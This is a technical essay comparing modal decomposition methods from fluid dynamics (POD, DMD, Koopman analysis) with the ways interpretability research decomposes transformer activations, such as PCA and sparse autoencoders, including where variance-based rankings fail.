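# Choosing a basis for neural activations: what modal decomposition in fluid dynamics suggests

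## What do a flow and a neural network have in common, and what is a basis for either?

Modal decomposition is a family of methods for writing a complicated, changing state as a sum of fixed patterns, each multiplied by a number that varies. Fluid dynamicists use it to study wakes, jets and turbulence. *Modal decompositions in fluid mechanics* (Colonius, Towne and Schmidt) describes how the patterns help compress data, build small models that stand in for large simulations, and develop controllers.

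Mechanistic interpretability is AI research into how trained neural networks compute their outputs. One practical aim is to monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous behaviour. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) divide reverse engineering a network into three steps: decompose it into simpler parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions.

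Both fields use decomposition because the raw coordinates describe the system badly. The velocity at one grid point reveals little about a vortex that spans thousands of points. The activation of one neuron is also uninformative, because individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Researchers in both fields therefore look for better coordinates, and they have to choose a criterion for comparing them.

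### From recordings to a matrix

The common starting point is the snapshot, a term that *Modal Analysis of Fluid Flows* (Taira, Hemati and colleagues, 2019) uses for flow data collected at one instant. An earlier overview with the same main title (Taira, Brunton and colleagues, 2017) explains how to turn a snapshot into a vector. In a two-dimensional flow, each grid point has two velocity components. Stacking all the horizontal components above all the vertical ones gives a single column vector with n entries, where n is twice the number of grid points. Placing m of these columns side by side, one per instant, gives the snapshot matrix X. Analysts usually subtract the average snapshot first, so that the columns hold only fluctuations.

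For a language model the recording works like this. A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token through a stack of layers. This running vector is the residual stream. A layer never replaces it; a layer adds to it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, writes the update in two steps, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) treats the addition as critical for the whole field:

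x_mid = x_l + attention(x_l)

x_(l+1) = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Attention brings in information from other tokens, while the feed-forward block works on each token separately. Each adds its output to the token's vector, so the vector at any layer equals the starting vector plus everything that earlier layers added. It is therefore natural to describe the vector as a sum of directions.

A snapshot of a transformer is the activation vector at one token and one layer. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the residual stream has 768 numbers, so a million tokens at one layer give a matrix with 768 rows and a million columns. This matrix has far more samples (columns) than dimensions (rows). Flow matrices usually have the opposite shape, because a grid has many points and each snapshot takes a lot of work to produce.

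### Modes, coefficients and the singular value decomposition

A decomposition writes each snapshot, minus the average, as

x = a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + a₃φ₃ + …

The vectors φ are the modes and stay the same for all snapshots. The numbers a are the coefficients and differ from one snapshot to the next. Taira and colleagues give a small example in their 2017 overview, a sine wave travelling along a line:

sin(ξ − ct) = cos(ct) sin(ξ) − sin(ct) cos(ξ)

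The modes are two fixed wave shapes, sin(ξ) and cos(ξ), a quarter of a wavelength apart. Their coefficients, cos(ct) and −sin(ct), oscillate in time. Two fixed modes are thus needed to represent one moving pattern, so each mode may not have a separate meaning.

Many sets of modes can represent the same data, so a method needs a criterion for choosing one. Proper orthogonal decomposition (POD), called principal component analysis (PCA) in statistics, picks the directions along which the data vary most. These modes are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which is XXᵀ divided by the number of snapshots. Entry i, j of this matrix is large when measurements i and j rise and fall together. Each eigenvalue is the variance along its mode, and the modes are at right angles to each other because the matrix is symmetric.

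The singular value decomposition produces all of this in one operation. It factors any rectangular matrix as

X = ΦΣΨᵀ

The columns of Φ are the modes, ranked by singular value. The diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values, whose squares are the eigenvalues of XXᵀ. The rows of ΣΨᵀ hold each mode's coefficients across the snapshots. If the sum is truncated after r modes, those modes capture at least as much variance as any other set of r orthogonal directions.

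A few modes are enough to describe some flows closely. Taira and colleagues (2019) simulate slow flow past a circular cylinder, which sheds vortices from its two sides in turn. The first two modes computed from 325 snapshots over eight shedding periods capture 94.84% of the kinetic energy of the fluctuations, and the first eight capture 99.97%. The modes come in pairs, as we would expect from the travelling sine wave.

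### Orthogonal bases and overcomplete dictionaries

An orthogonal basis for an n-dimensional space has n members, called modes here. Each vector has exactly one expansion in the basis. Each coefficient is the inner product of the vector with the corresponding mode, so it does not depend on which other modes the analyst kept.

An overcomplete dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions, so a vector's expansion is no longer unique. For example, three arrows of equal length in a plane, 120 degrees apart, sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three coefficients does not change the vector they describe. Every vector therefore has infinitely many expansions, and the method needs a rule for choosing one.

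Sparse coding chooses an expansion with few active members. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, state the problem as a search for a dictionary D and codes z that minimise the average of

‖x − Dz‖² + λR(z)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises codes that use too much of the dictionary. R is typically the sum of the absolute values of the entries of z, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) solves the same problem using a small network, the encoder, that computes z directly from x without a new optimisation for each activation.

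The GPT-2 SAE dictionaries in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) have about 32,000 directions for 768 dimensions, roughly 43 times as many. Researchers use dictionaries this large because they suspect superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions that are rarely active together. Such a dictionary is not strictly a basis, because its directions are linearly dependent, but researchers often call it an "overcomplete basis".

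### Two candidates for time

A flow has one time axis. A transformer has two axes that could play the part, and neither fits perfectly.

The first candidate is depth. Each layer adds an increment to the current state, which resembles Euler's method for solving a differential equation, where a small step is added to the present state to get the next one. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reviews work that starts from this resemblance, including *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025), which treats the residual stream as a dynamical system evolving across layers. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (Kayal and Dashti, 2026) pairs the state at each layer with the state at the next. With 100 prompts per school or college subject and the 36 layers of the model Qwen2.5-3B, this gives 3,600 pairs per subject.

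Token position is the alternative. Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDIntel*, stay at one layer and let the columns of the snapshot matrix follow the text, one token after another. (They record the output of the layer's feed-forward block and leave the residual stream itself aside.)

A network's depth can reasonably be treated as time, because the network computes each layer from the one before. But the series of layers is short, and each layer has its own weights, so the rule for computing the next step changes at every layer, whereas a flow obeys the same equations at every instant.

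From token to token at a fixed layer, the weights stay the same and the series can be long. But a token's state at layer 10 is computed from the layer 9 states of that token and earlier ones, not from the previous token's state at layer 10. Joshi and colleagues write each hidden state as a function of all the words so far, then approximate it as a linear function of the preceding hidden state alone. Such a map can describe how states tend to follow each other in a text, but it does not correspond to any step the network carries out. Each new word is also an external input that changes the state.

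### How the two fields got their methods

Leask and McDonell (2019), in *On the Physical Interpretation of Proper Orthogonal Decomposition and Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, trace POD to Karl Pearson's principal component analysis of 1901. John Lumley brought it to turbulence research in 1967 as an objective procedure for extracting coherent structures, the organised patterns that persist in a turbulent flow.

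Lumley's theory covered space and time together, and for statistically steady flows it leads to a separate set of modes at each frequency. Fluid dynamicists now call that version spectral POD, or SPOD, but for decades most of them used a simpler version with modes in space only. Towne, Schmidt and Colonius (2017), in *Spectral proper orthogonal decomposition and its relationship to dynamic mode decomposition*, give largely practical reasons for this. SPOD needs recordings that resolve the motion in time, which the standard camera-based technique could not supply until recently, and it needs long simulations.

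For a large grid, the n × n covariance matrix is too big to handle. Lawrence Sirovich pointed out in 1987 that the m × m matrix XᵀX has the same nonzero eigenvalues. Each eigenvector ψ of XᵀX with nonzero eigenvalue λ gives the spatial mode Xψ/√λ. For the cylinder wake above, this matrix is 325 × 325 whatever the size of the grid. Sirovich's "method of snapshots" became the most widely used form of POD.

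Critics complained that the averaging behind space-only POD discards how the flow changes over time. Peter Schmid's dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), presented in a talk with Jörn Sesterhenn in 2008 and published in full in 2010, was partly a response. DMD fits the linear map that best carries each snapshot to the next and uses that map's eigenvectors as modes.

Sparse dictionaries have a different origin. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a dictionary that could rebuild small patches of natural photographs using only a few elements at a time. The elements they found were short oriented edges, similar to the patterns that excite cells in the primary visual cortex. Interpretability researchers had been applying PCA and related methods to network activations, but according to Sharkey and colleagues, these methods became less popular because they cannot find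 more directions than there are dimensions. From 2023 several groups trained sparse autoencoders on language models, and by early 2025 sparse dictionary learning was the most popular family of unsupervised decomposition methods in interpretability.

When fluid dynamicists became dissatisfied with POD, many of them changed its input data to include time again. Interpretability researchers instead replaced the requirement that directions be orthogonal with a sparsity constraint, and mostly continued to treat the data as unordered.

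### What goes into each objective

That difference suggests sorting the methods by which data enter the objective and by how much those data can be shuffled without changing the answer.

| Input to the objective | For flows | For activations | Harmless shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vectors | POD | PCA, standard SAEs | Any |
| Pairs of successive states | DMD | DMD over depth or tokens, transcoders | Any that keep the pairs together |
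| Windows of a series | SPOD | Crosscoders, over a window of layers | Any that move whole windows |
| States plus responses or gradients | Balanced POD | Methods that add the gradient of an output | Any within each set |

POD gives the same modes regardless of the order of the snapshots, because it uses only the matrix XXᵀ, which is the sum of xxᵀ over all snapshots. For example, it gives the same modes when the film of a wake is played backwards, so that the vortices travel upstream. Leask and McDonell regard this as a drawback in a tool for studying dynamics, though it also means that the snapshots need not be evenly spaced in time.

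Standard SAEs also have this property because their training loss is a sum over single vectors, so shuffling the vectors has no effect beyond the usual randomness of training. Lubana and colleagues interpret the objective in Bayesian terms, as a prior under which the codes at different tokens are independent and follow the same distribution. Under that prior, the number of active features has the same distribution at the start of a text as it does a thousand words in.

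An SAE's training objective ignores which activation came next, but the SAE can still learn a direction that depends on context. The activations are shuffled only after they are recorded, and by then attention has already mixed information from earlier words into each one.

DMD takes snapshots in pairs, which a researcher can pool from different runs or prompts in any order. *Data-driven modal decomposition methods as feature detection techniques for flow problems* (2022) contrasts POD modes, which are orthogonal but mix frequencies, with DMD modes, which have one frequency each but need not be orthogonal and can overlap in space. Transcoders, a variant of the SAE, also work on pairs, taking activations at one point in the network and reconstructing those of the next layer.

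SPOD needs longer stretches of the recording. The analyst cuts the recording into blocks, which may overlap, takes the Fourier transform of each block, groups the results by frequency, and runs POD on each group. Crosscoders are loosely comparable in that they can reconstruct the activations of many layers at once, but they involve no frequencies.

Balanced POD also takes into account which directions affect the output. It needs one set of simulations to record how the linearised flow responds to an impulse at each input, and another to solve the adjoint equations, which show which states each output is sensitive to. The method keeps directions that the inputs excite strongly and that strongly affect the outputs. Adjoint equations can't be run as a physical experiment, so balanced POD is mostly limited to simulations. These sensitivities are easier to get for neural networks, because backpropagation,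 the algorithm used to train them, computes the gradient of any output with respect to any activation.

A method can be sparse and also use the time order of its data. *Sparse Koopman Autoencoders Identify Local Dynamical Regimes in Multibasin Systems* (2026) trains a sparse encoder together with a linear map that advances the code in time, so learning to predict later states influences which entries of the code become active. Sparse dictionaries are usually fitted to unordered data, but this seems to be more a habit than a necessity.

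### Where the comparison is weak

A flow obeys the Navier–Stokes equations, which fit on a couple of lines, and its modes inherit some of their structure. If every snapshot of a flow is incompressible and at rest along the walls, every POD mode is too, which gives a way to check a proposed mode. A transformer's rule is also known exactly, but it consists of millions or billions of trained weights, which provide no similar check on a proposed direction.

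A flow also occupies physical space, so researchers can map a mode back onto the grid and look at it. They can recognise a row of alternating vortices at once. A direction in GPT-2's residual stream, by contrast, is a list of 768 numbers in no meaningful order. To find out what it represents, researchers have to either collect the texts that activate it or change it and observe how the output changes.

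Which direction has the most variance depends on how one measures length, and Towne and colleagues stress that the choice of inner product determines the modes. If two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 4 and 1, PCA ranks the first one higher. If a change of units multiplies the second by 3, its variance becomes 9 and the ranking flips. For velocities in an incompressible flow, kinetic energy provides a natural measure, since it is proportional to the squared length of the velocity vector. But an analyst can also apply POD to vorticity, the local rate of spin, which ranks modes by a different quantity.

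Activations have no agreed definition of energy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies SAEs to models that detect suicidal thoughts in text, rescales its activations so that their average squared length equals the number of dimensions. This is a sensible convention, but no physical law requires it. Raw length also matters little in the network. A normalisation step comes before each attention head, as *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) sets out, so doubling the whole residual vector leaves the head's input almost unchanged.

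Activation vectors also tend to get longer with depth, as each layer adds its output to the stream. Fernando and Guitchounts report that activations accelerate and become denser over the layers. If we pool all layers into one snapshot matrix, the last few are likely to dominate the covariance simply because their vectors are longer.

Attention causes a deeper problem. A flow snapshot contains everything that determines the next instant, apart from outside forcing and the boundaries. The usual snapshot of a transformer contains only one token's activation vector, but that token's vector at the next layer also depends on the vectors of earlier tokens. Some theorists model attention as a system of interacting particles, one per token, and in that model the usual snapshot records a single particle. A complete snapshot would stack the vectors of every token, so its size would change with the length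 of the text.

Finally, the two fields judge the size of a basis differently. In the cylinder wake, eight modes represent the velocities at every grid point, and researchers count needing so few modes as success. An SAE on GPT-2 turns 768 numbers into about 32,000, nearly all of them zero. If features do outnumber dimensions, an analyst learns very little from the total number of features, and the description can be compact only in how few are active at once.

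## When does ranking directions by variance work, and when does it fail?

POD solves a well-defined problem exactly. Suppose we can keep only one direction, a unit vector φ, and want it to account for as much of the data as possible. With the average already subtracted, the amount of snapshot x along φ is φᵀx. The mean of its square over all snapshots is φᵀRφ, where R is the covariance matrix. To maximise this while holding the length of φ at 1, we introduce a Lagrange multiplier λ and set the gradient of

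φᵀRφ − λ(φᵀφ − 1)

to zero. This gives

Rφ = λφ

so φ has to be an eigenvector of R. Multiplying both sides by φᵀ shows that the variance along φ equals λ, and the best choice is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Keeping r orthogonal directions splits each snapshot into a part within their span and a remainder at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the snapshot, so the subspace that captures the most variance also leaves the smallest squared error. Any subspace captures a variance of

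w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + w_nλ_n

where wᵢ is the squared length of the projection of eigenvector i onto the subspace. Each w lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to r. The sum is largest when the r biggest eigenvalues have a weight of 1 and the others 0. The average squared error is then λ_(r+1) + … + λ_n, and no other r-dimensional linear subspace has a smaller one.

The guarantee applies to the average error over the snapshots supplied, so the error on a rare event can be large. Suppose a flow bursts in one snapshot out of 1,000, moving 3 units along a direction in which it otherwise stays still. The variance along that direction is about 0.009. Jitter of 0.1 units in every snapshot along another direction gives a variance of 0.01, so the jitter direction ranks higher.

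The theorem also applies only to linear reconstruction, not to how the system evolves. In their 2017 overview, Taira and colleagues consider it a weakness of POD that it orders modes by energy rather than dynamical importance.

### The cylinder wake and its missing mode

The cylinder wake is one of the most favourable cases for POD. Taira and colleagues simulate it at a Reynolds number (the ratio of inertia to viscosity) of 100, where four modes contain 98.68% of the fluctuations' kinetic energy and six contain 99.85%.

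The modes come in pairs because the vortices drift downstream, and representing a moving pattern takes two fixed patterns, as with the travelling sine wave. The modes of this periodic wake closely resemble a Fourier decomposition, as *Recursive dynamic mode decomposition of a transient cylinder wake* (2015) points out, and later pairs act as higher harmonics.

With so few modes, it is tempting to build a small model of the flow from them. The usual method is Galerkin projection: substitute the sum of modes into the Navier–Stokes equations, then take the inner product with each mode in turn. This leaves one ordinary differential equation per coefficient,

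daᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Fᵢⱼaⱼ + Σⱼₖ Gᵢⱼₖaⱼaₖ

where a₀ is always 1 and stands for the mean flow. The constants F and G depend only on the mean flow, the modes and the Reynolds number, so a computer can work them out once and then run the model cheaply.

These models were fragile. According to Taira and colleagues, Deane and co-workers found in 1991 that the oscillations of a four-mode model slowly grow without limit, while six modes gave better results. *On long-term boundedness of Galerkin models* (2013) reports that an eight-mode model reproduces the shedding if it starts close to it, but that from some other starting points its solution grows without limit. POD models also tend to greatly overestimate how long a flow takes to settle. *Optimal Nonlinear Eddy Viscosity in Galerkin Models of Turbulent Flows* (2014) illustrates this with a two-mode model of this wake.

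The reason lies in how shedding begins. At this Reynolds number the equations also have a steady solution without shedding, but it is unstable, so a tiny disturbance grows into a train of vortices. As the vortices strengthen, they change the average flow, which slows their growth until their strength levels off. To reproduce this feedback, a model needs a coordinate for the change in the average flow. The POD modes lack one because they come from fully developed shedding, in which the average no longer changes. *Multiscale model reduction for incompressible flows* (2022), for example, computes eight modes from 100 snapshots of a single shedding period.

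In 2003 Bernd Noack and co-authors added the missing coordinate by hand. Their "shift mode" is the difference between the mean flow u₀ and the steady solution u_s, minus its components along the existing modes:

φ_Δ ∝ (u₀ − u_s) − Σᵢ ⟨u₀ − u_s, φᵢ⟩φᵢ

The result is then scaled to unit length. Taira and colleagues note that three modes, the shift mode and the first pair, are enough to follow the transient. A nine-mode version reproduces all the key physical features of the vortex street, though *Promoting global stability in data-driven models of quadratic nonlinear dynamics* (2021) finds that it gets the timing of the transient slightly wrong.

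POD can find the shift mode without help if the snapshots include the transient. In *Recursive dynamic mode decomposition of a transient cylinder wake*, it appears as the third mode. The failure was therefore partly due to sampling, because fully developed shedding has almost no variance along the shift mode and no ranking by variance could have picked it out. However, Taira and colleagues advise analysing the onset, the transient and the settled shedding separately, since mixing them makes the modes harder to interpret.

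The same problem can arise with activations. If a direction hardly varies over the texts in a sample, PCA will rank it low or miss it, even if the model relies on it for other texts.

### The norm behind the ranking

A weight matrix W makes the dependence of POD on the measure of length explicit. The inner product of x and y becomes xᵀWy and the POD problem becomes

XXᵀWφ = λφ

For flows on an uneven grid, W holds the volume of each cell. Without these weights, a region with ten times as many grid points per unit volume would count ten times as much, and the leading modes would favour regions where the grid is finest.

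The choice of W can remove the ranking. If R is invertible and W is its inverse, then RWφ = φ for every φ, so all directions have the same eigenvalue. Statisticians call this rescaling whitening. Activations have no agreed definition of energy, so it is hard to rule out this choice.

### Why moving structures need many modes

Two modes capture much of the variance in the cylinder wake because the wake resembles a travelling sine wave, and a sine wave shifted by any distance is still a combination of the same two shapes. A narrow travelling pulse needs more modes because it contains many wavelengths, each of which needs its own pair.

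Koike, Mohan and colleagues (2026) test this in *Sparse POD Mode Selection and Manifold Dimensionality Reduction with Neural Networks* with a bump that moves at constant speed along a line of 1,024 grid points. A single number, the bump's position, completely describes each of the 1,000 snapshots, yet 15 POD modes still leave a relative error on the order of 10%.

The Kolmogorov n-width measures this difficulty. Ahmed, Pawar and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced order modeling of fluid flows*, define it as

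d_n(M) = inf over S, sup over q in M, of ‖q − P_S q‖

Here M is the set of states the system passes through, S is any n-dimensional linear subspace, and P_S projects onto it. For each subspace we find the state it represents worst, then choose the subspace for which this worst error, d_n, is smallest. (POD minimises the average error instead, so its subspace may not attain the n-width.) If d_n falls quickly as n grows, a few modes can represent every state well. It usually falls slowly in flows that carry structures along, and then no choice of a few linear modes can represent every state well.

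Turbulent flows have more scales of motion, so they need more modes. For a turbulent flow over an aerofoil at a Reynolds number of 23,000, Taira and colleagues report that the first four modes capture only about 19% of the fluctuations, compared with 98.68% for four modes in the cylinder wake. Discarding the rest can also destabilise a Galerkin model. Turbulent energy passes from large eddies to small ones, where viscosity turns it into heat, so a model without the small eddies cannot dissipate energy properly. In shear flows, weak disturbances can also have large effects downstream, which is why balanced truncation also ranks directions by their influence on the output.

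Koike and colleagues use POD modes but don't select them by energy ranking alone. Their method, SparseModesNet, starts with the 100 leading modes as candidates. During training, a gradually rising penalty removes candidates until 15 remain. The method describes a snapshot by the coefficients of these 15 modes, and a neural network estimates the rest of the flow from those coefficients.

They apply it to 1,000 snapshots of turbulent flow in a channel, treating two velocity components separately. For the component along the channel, the errors with 15 modes are:

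- about 4% for ordinary POD
- 0.077% for a network decoder using the 15 leading modes
- 0.066% for a network decoder using the 15 selected modes

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the decoder. Selecting modes matters more for the component perpendicular to the wall, where it cuts the error by a third, to 0.87%. Ten of the 15 modes selected for this component rank between 36th and 60th by energy.

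This is consistent with the optimality theorem, which assumes that the snapshot is rebuilt as a weighted sum of the kept modes. A nonlinear decoder can also use a coefficient to predict other coefficients, so a weak mode may be more useful than a strong one. Koike and colleagues conclude that energy is not an optimal criterion for selecting modes in turbulent systems. Their results suggest a weaker conclusion, since the leading modes did almost as well in two of their three turbulent or chaotic cases. The reported errors are very low, but they cover all the snapshots, apparently including those used for training, and a decoder with several hundred nonlinear terms may partly memorise 1,000 examples. Memorisation should affect the comparison between leading and selected modes less, because both use the same decoder.

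### How much variance do leading components hold in language models?

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measured the residual stream in the middle layers of ten models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B, and found that a single direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. Judged by this share alone, language models look even better suited to PCA than the cylinder wake.

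The cause is a small number of huge values, called massive activations, which occur in a few coordinates at a few token positions. Early feed-forward layers produce these values, which create attention sinks, tokens that draw a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. Suppose a model has 4,096 coordinates, each with a variance of 1, except that one coordinate jumps to 3,000 at the first token of every text. If the texts are 256 tokens long, that coordinate has a variance of about 35,000, roughly 90% of the total. If they are 1,024 tokens long, its share drops to about 68%, even though the network hasn't changed.

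Massive activations occur at different token positions in different models, so dropping the first token doesn't always solve the problem. When Delisle and Tan leave it out, the leading component's share of the variance falls from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but remains at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

A dominant component also makes "variance explained" a poor score for any decomposition, including an SAE. If the leading component holds a share w₁ of the variance and the method reproduces it almost perfectly, the reported error understates the error on everything else by a factor of about 1/(1 − w₁). The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the total variance but miss 33% of the variance outside the leading component, so this factor is roughly 890. SAEs with 64 active features still explain more of the variance outside the leading component than 64 principal components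 do.

Rescaling the activations gives a less extreme result. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) scales every activation vector to unit length before running PCA, so that tokens with longer vectors don't count for more. With all layers pooled, 30 components out of roughly 5,000 dimensions then hold between 40% and 90% of the variance in six models. However, the prompts all consist of worked examples for the model to imitate, and more varied text might well need more components.

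### POD of attention matrices

A snapshot can be an attention matrix instead of an activation vector. Entry i, j of the matrix is the attention weight from token i to token j. *Multiscale POD of Transformer Attention Fields* (Zeris, 2026) uses such matrices from small, six-layer models that predict Shakespeare one character at a time. For each text, Zeris averages the matrices of a layer's eight heads, subtracts the average over all texts and flattens the 256 × 256 result into a vector. An optional filter first reduces the weight of distant pairs of characters.

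In layers 3 to 6 of one model, 91 or 92 modes hold 90% of the energy, so these matrices are far less compressible than the cylinder wake. Zeris reports more than 150 modes for layers 1 and 2, but this can't be a measured count because the calculation used 150 snapshots, which span at most 149 directions after the mean is subtracted. The other numbers are uncertain too, because the paper elsewhere gives the number of snapshots as 1,000, and it gives the first mode's share of the energy as 6–9% in one passage and over 60% in another.

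The modes are fairly easy to look at, since both axes of an attention matrix are positions in the text. In layer 2, the first mode falls off smoothly with distance. In layer 4, it peaks at a distance of 10 to 15 characters, which Zeris connects with word boundaries but does not test against linguistic labels. Zeris borrows only the method from fluid dynamics. Attention does not obey the Navier–Stokes equations, and we can't infer a mode's meaning or causal role from its energy.

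### What a reader sees in a principal component

Principal components of activation vectors are harder to interpret, partly for algebraic reasons. Suppose a model represents two unrelated concepts by unit vectors u₁ and u₂ that are 60 degrees apart, and each concept's strength varies independently with variance 1. The principal components are then proportional to u₁ + u₂, with 75% of the variance, and u₁ − u₂, with 25%. The texts that score highest on the first component mix both concepts. The second component has one concept at each end, as if they were opposites. Neither component matches a single concept, although together they describe the data perfectly.

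Even when the two concepts are orthogonal, PCA may not return u₁ and u₂ if the concepts vary equally. The eigenvalues are then the same, so any rotation of the two axes is an equally valid solution.

In real models, too, a readable direction can have a little variance or a lot. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) fits directions that separate true statements from false ones and measures the share of variance each holds at layer 25. The share ranges from 0.49% to 29.3% across eight tasks. In the lowest case, the direction of greatest variance orthogonal to the truth direction holds 28.17%, more than fifty times as much. In two other tasks, the truth direction holds more variance than any direction orthogonal to it.

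High variance doesn't mean that a model depends on a direction, either. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) found that the eight directions with the most variance changed the prediction loss by only 0.12 nats, while eight directions chosen for their effect on the output changed it by 6.0 nats.

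## What is gained by fitting directions to how the state changes?

POD ignores the order of the snapshots. Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) fits a linear map from each snapshot to the next, so it can also show which way the vortices in a wake travel and whether they are growing.

### How DMD works

The calculation has five steps.

1. Put the snapshots into two matrices. X holds all but the last snapshot and Y all but the first, so each column of Y comes one time step after the same column of X.
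2. Look for the matrix A that makes Y ≈ AX with the smallest squared error. The solution is A = YX⁺, where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X. For a flow with a million numbers per snapshot, A would have a trillion entries, so the remaining steps avoid computing it.
3. Take the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ and keep only the r largest singular values.
4. Compute the r × r matrix Ã = UᵀYVΣ⁻¹, which is A restricted to the directions in U.
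5. Find the eigenvalues λ and eigenvectors w of Ã. Each eigenvector gives a mode φ = YVΣ⁻¹w.

The fitted rule multiplies each mode by its own λ at every step. After k steps the state is therefore approximately

b₁λ₁ᵏφ₁ + b₂λ₂ᵏφ₂ + …

where the numbers b are the amounts of each mode in the first snapshot.

Step 3 is POD without subtracting the average, so DMD also loses directions with very little variance before it fits anything.

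DMD also has no natural ranking of its modes. An analyst can rank them by their size in the first snapshot, by their total contribution to the recording or by how slowly they decay. These rankings can differ, because a mode that is large in the first snapshot may vanish after a few steps.

### Reading an eigenvalue

An eigenvalue is usually a complex number. Its absolute value is the factor by which the mode grows or shrinks at each step, and its angle is how far the mode moves through its cycle. With snapshots Δt apart,

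growth rate = ln|λ| / Δt

frequency = arg(λ) / (2πΔt)

If the snapshots are 0.1 seconds apart and λ has an absolute value of 0.9 and an angle of 30 degrees, the mode loses 10% of its amplitude at each step and completes a cycle in 12 steps, or 1.2 seconds.

The travelling sine wave shows what this adds to POD. It needed two POD modes, sin(ξ) and cos(ξ), with coefficients a₁ and a₂. From one snapshot to the next, the coefficients turn through the angle θ = cΔt:

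a₁′ = a₁ cos θ + a₂ sin θ

a₂′ = −a₁ sin θ + a₂ cos θ

The eigenvalues of this rotation are e^(iθ) and e^(−iθ), and the modes are sin(ξ) ± i cos(ξ). DMD combines the two shapes into one complex pattern and its conjugate, with a single frequency. If the wave travels the other way, the two modes swap eigenvalues, so DMD also identifies the direction of travel.

DMD can identify periods far longer than the time window of the data, as Page and Kerswell (2018) point out in *Koopman mode expansions between simple invariant solutions*. A mode that turns by one degree per step has a period of 360 steps, and clean data from 50 steps would be enough to find it. This could be useful for transformers, which often have only a few dozen layers. Each step in depth is one layer, so an eigenvalue of 1.1 means growth of 10% per layer.

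### The Koopman operator and closure

Neither the Navier–Stokes equations nor a transformer layer is linear, so it may seem odd to fit a linear map to them. The usual justification comes from work by Bernard Koopman in 1931. Let F be the rule that takes the state x to the next state. We can choose any function g of the state, such as the pressure at one point, and follow its value. The Koopman operator K turns g into the function that gives its value one step later:

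(Kg)(x) = g(F(x))

K is linear even if F isn't, because advancing the sum of two functions gives the sum of the advanced functions. But K acts on an infinite-dimensional space of functions, which makes it difficult to work with. Its eigenfunctions are the functions that K multiplies by a number λ, so they grow, decay or oscillate in a simple way even when the state's motion is complicated.

A computer needs a finite list of functions. *Residual Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (Colbrook, Ayton and Szőke, 2022) explains the standard approach, extended DMD. The analyst chooses functions ψ₁, …, ψ_N, evaluates them on every snapshot and its successor, and finds the N × N matrix that best predicts the successors' values from the snapshots' values. Plain DMD is the special case in which the functions are linear in the state. Fluid dynamicists call the list of functions a dictionary. An SAE's encoder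 also computes a list of functions of the activation, so it can serve as a dictionary in this sense too.

The method is exact if the list is closed, meaning that K turns every function in the list into a linear combination of functions in the list. Here is a small nonlinear system:

x′ = 0.9x

y′ = 0.5y + x²

The functions x and y alone are not closed, since predicting the next value of y requires x². If we add x² as a third function, its next value is 0.81x², a multiple of itself. The three functions now evolve exactly linearly, with eigenvalues 0.9, 0.5 and 0.81.

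We can't always repair a list this way. For x′ = 1.1x − 0.1x³ we need x³, but the next value of x³ contains x⁹, and the next value of x⁹ contains x²⁷. Colbrook and colleagues say that people commonly assume a useful finite closed list exists, and that this assumption is often incorrect. Without one, extended DMD approximates a different operator, which advances a function by one step and then projects the result back onto the list. More snapshots improve the estimate of this projected operator but don't close the list.

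### How DMD fails on flows

Measurement noise makes DMD results systematically wrong. Dawson, Hemati and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing and correcting for the effect of sensor noise*, derive the bias for general data, but a single coordinate is enough to show where it comes from. The least-squares estimate of λ divides the average of xx′ by the average of x². Independent noise of variance σ² leaves the first average unchanged but adds σ² to the second. If the signal has a mean square of S, the estimate is

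λS / (S + σ²)

With S = 1 and σ = 0.3, a signal that never decays appears to lose about 8% per step, however many snapshots we collect. Dawson and colleagues offer three corrections: subtract the bias using the known noise level, combine fits made forwards and backwards in time, or use a version of least squares that allows for errors in both matrices. This bias should matter less for neural networks, because researchers can read activations directly from the computer's memory.

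Spurious modes are a more general problem because they can appear even in clean data. If the list of functions isn't closed, some eigenvalues of the fitted matrix may have nothing to do with the Koopman operator. *Beyond expectations* (2023) notes that spurious modes can accumulate as the list grows, so a longer list does not necessarily help. A finite approximation can also miss a genuine part of the spectrum, which *Avoiding spectral pollution for transfer operators using residuals* (2025) calls "spectral invisibility". Turbulent flows can have a continuous spectrum, which no finite matrix has.

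Fortunately, there is a direct check. Take a candidate eigenvalue λ and its function g, and see whether g really gets multiplied by λ between snapshots. The squared relative residual is

Σ |g(x′) − λg(x)|² / Σ |g(x)|²

with both sums running over all snapshot pairs. Colbrook and colleagues stress that we have to measure the residual against the Koopman operator itself. Checking that g is an eigenvector of the fitted matrix is no use, because even a spurious eigenvector passes that test. They discard candidates with large residuals and can also rank the rest by residual, which gives better accuracy with fewer modes than the traditional ranking by the size of the modes.

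A small residual also limits how fast prediction error grows. According to *Beyond expectations*, if the relative residual is at most ε, the error after n steps is of order nε. For a transformer with 36 layers, ε would need to be well below 1/36 for a mode to describe all the layers reliably.

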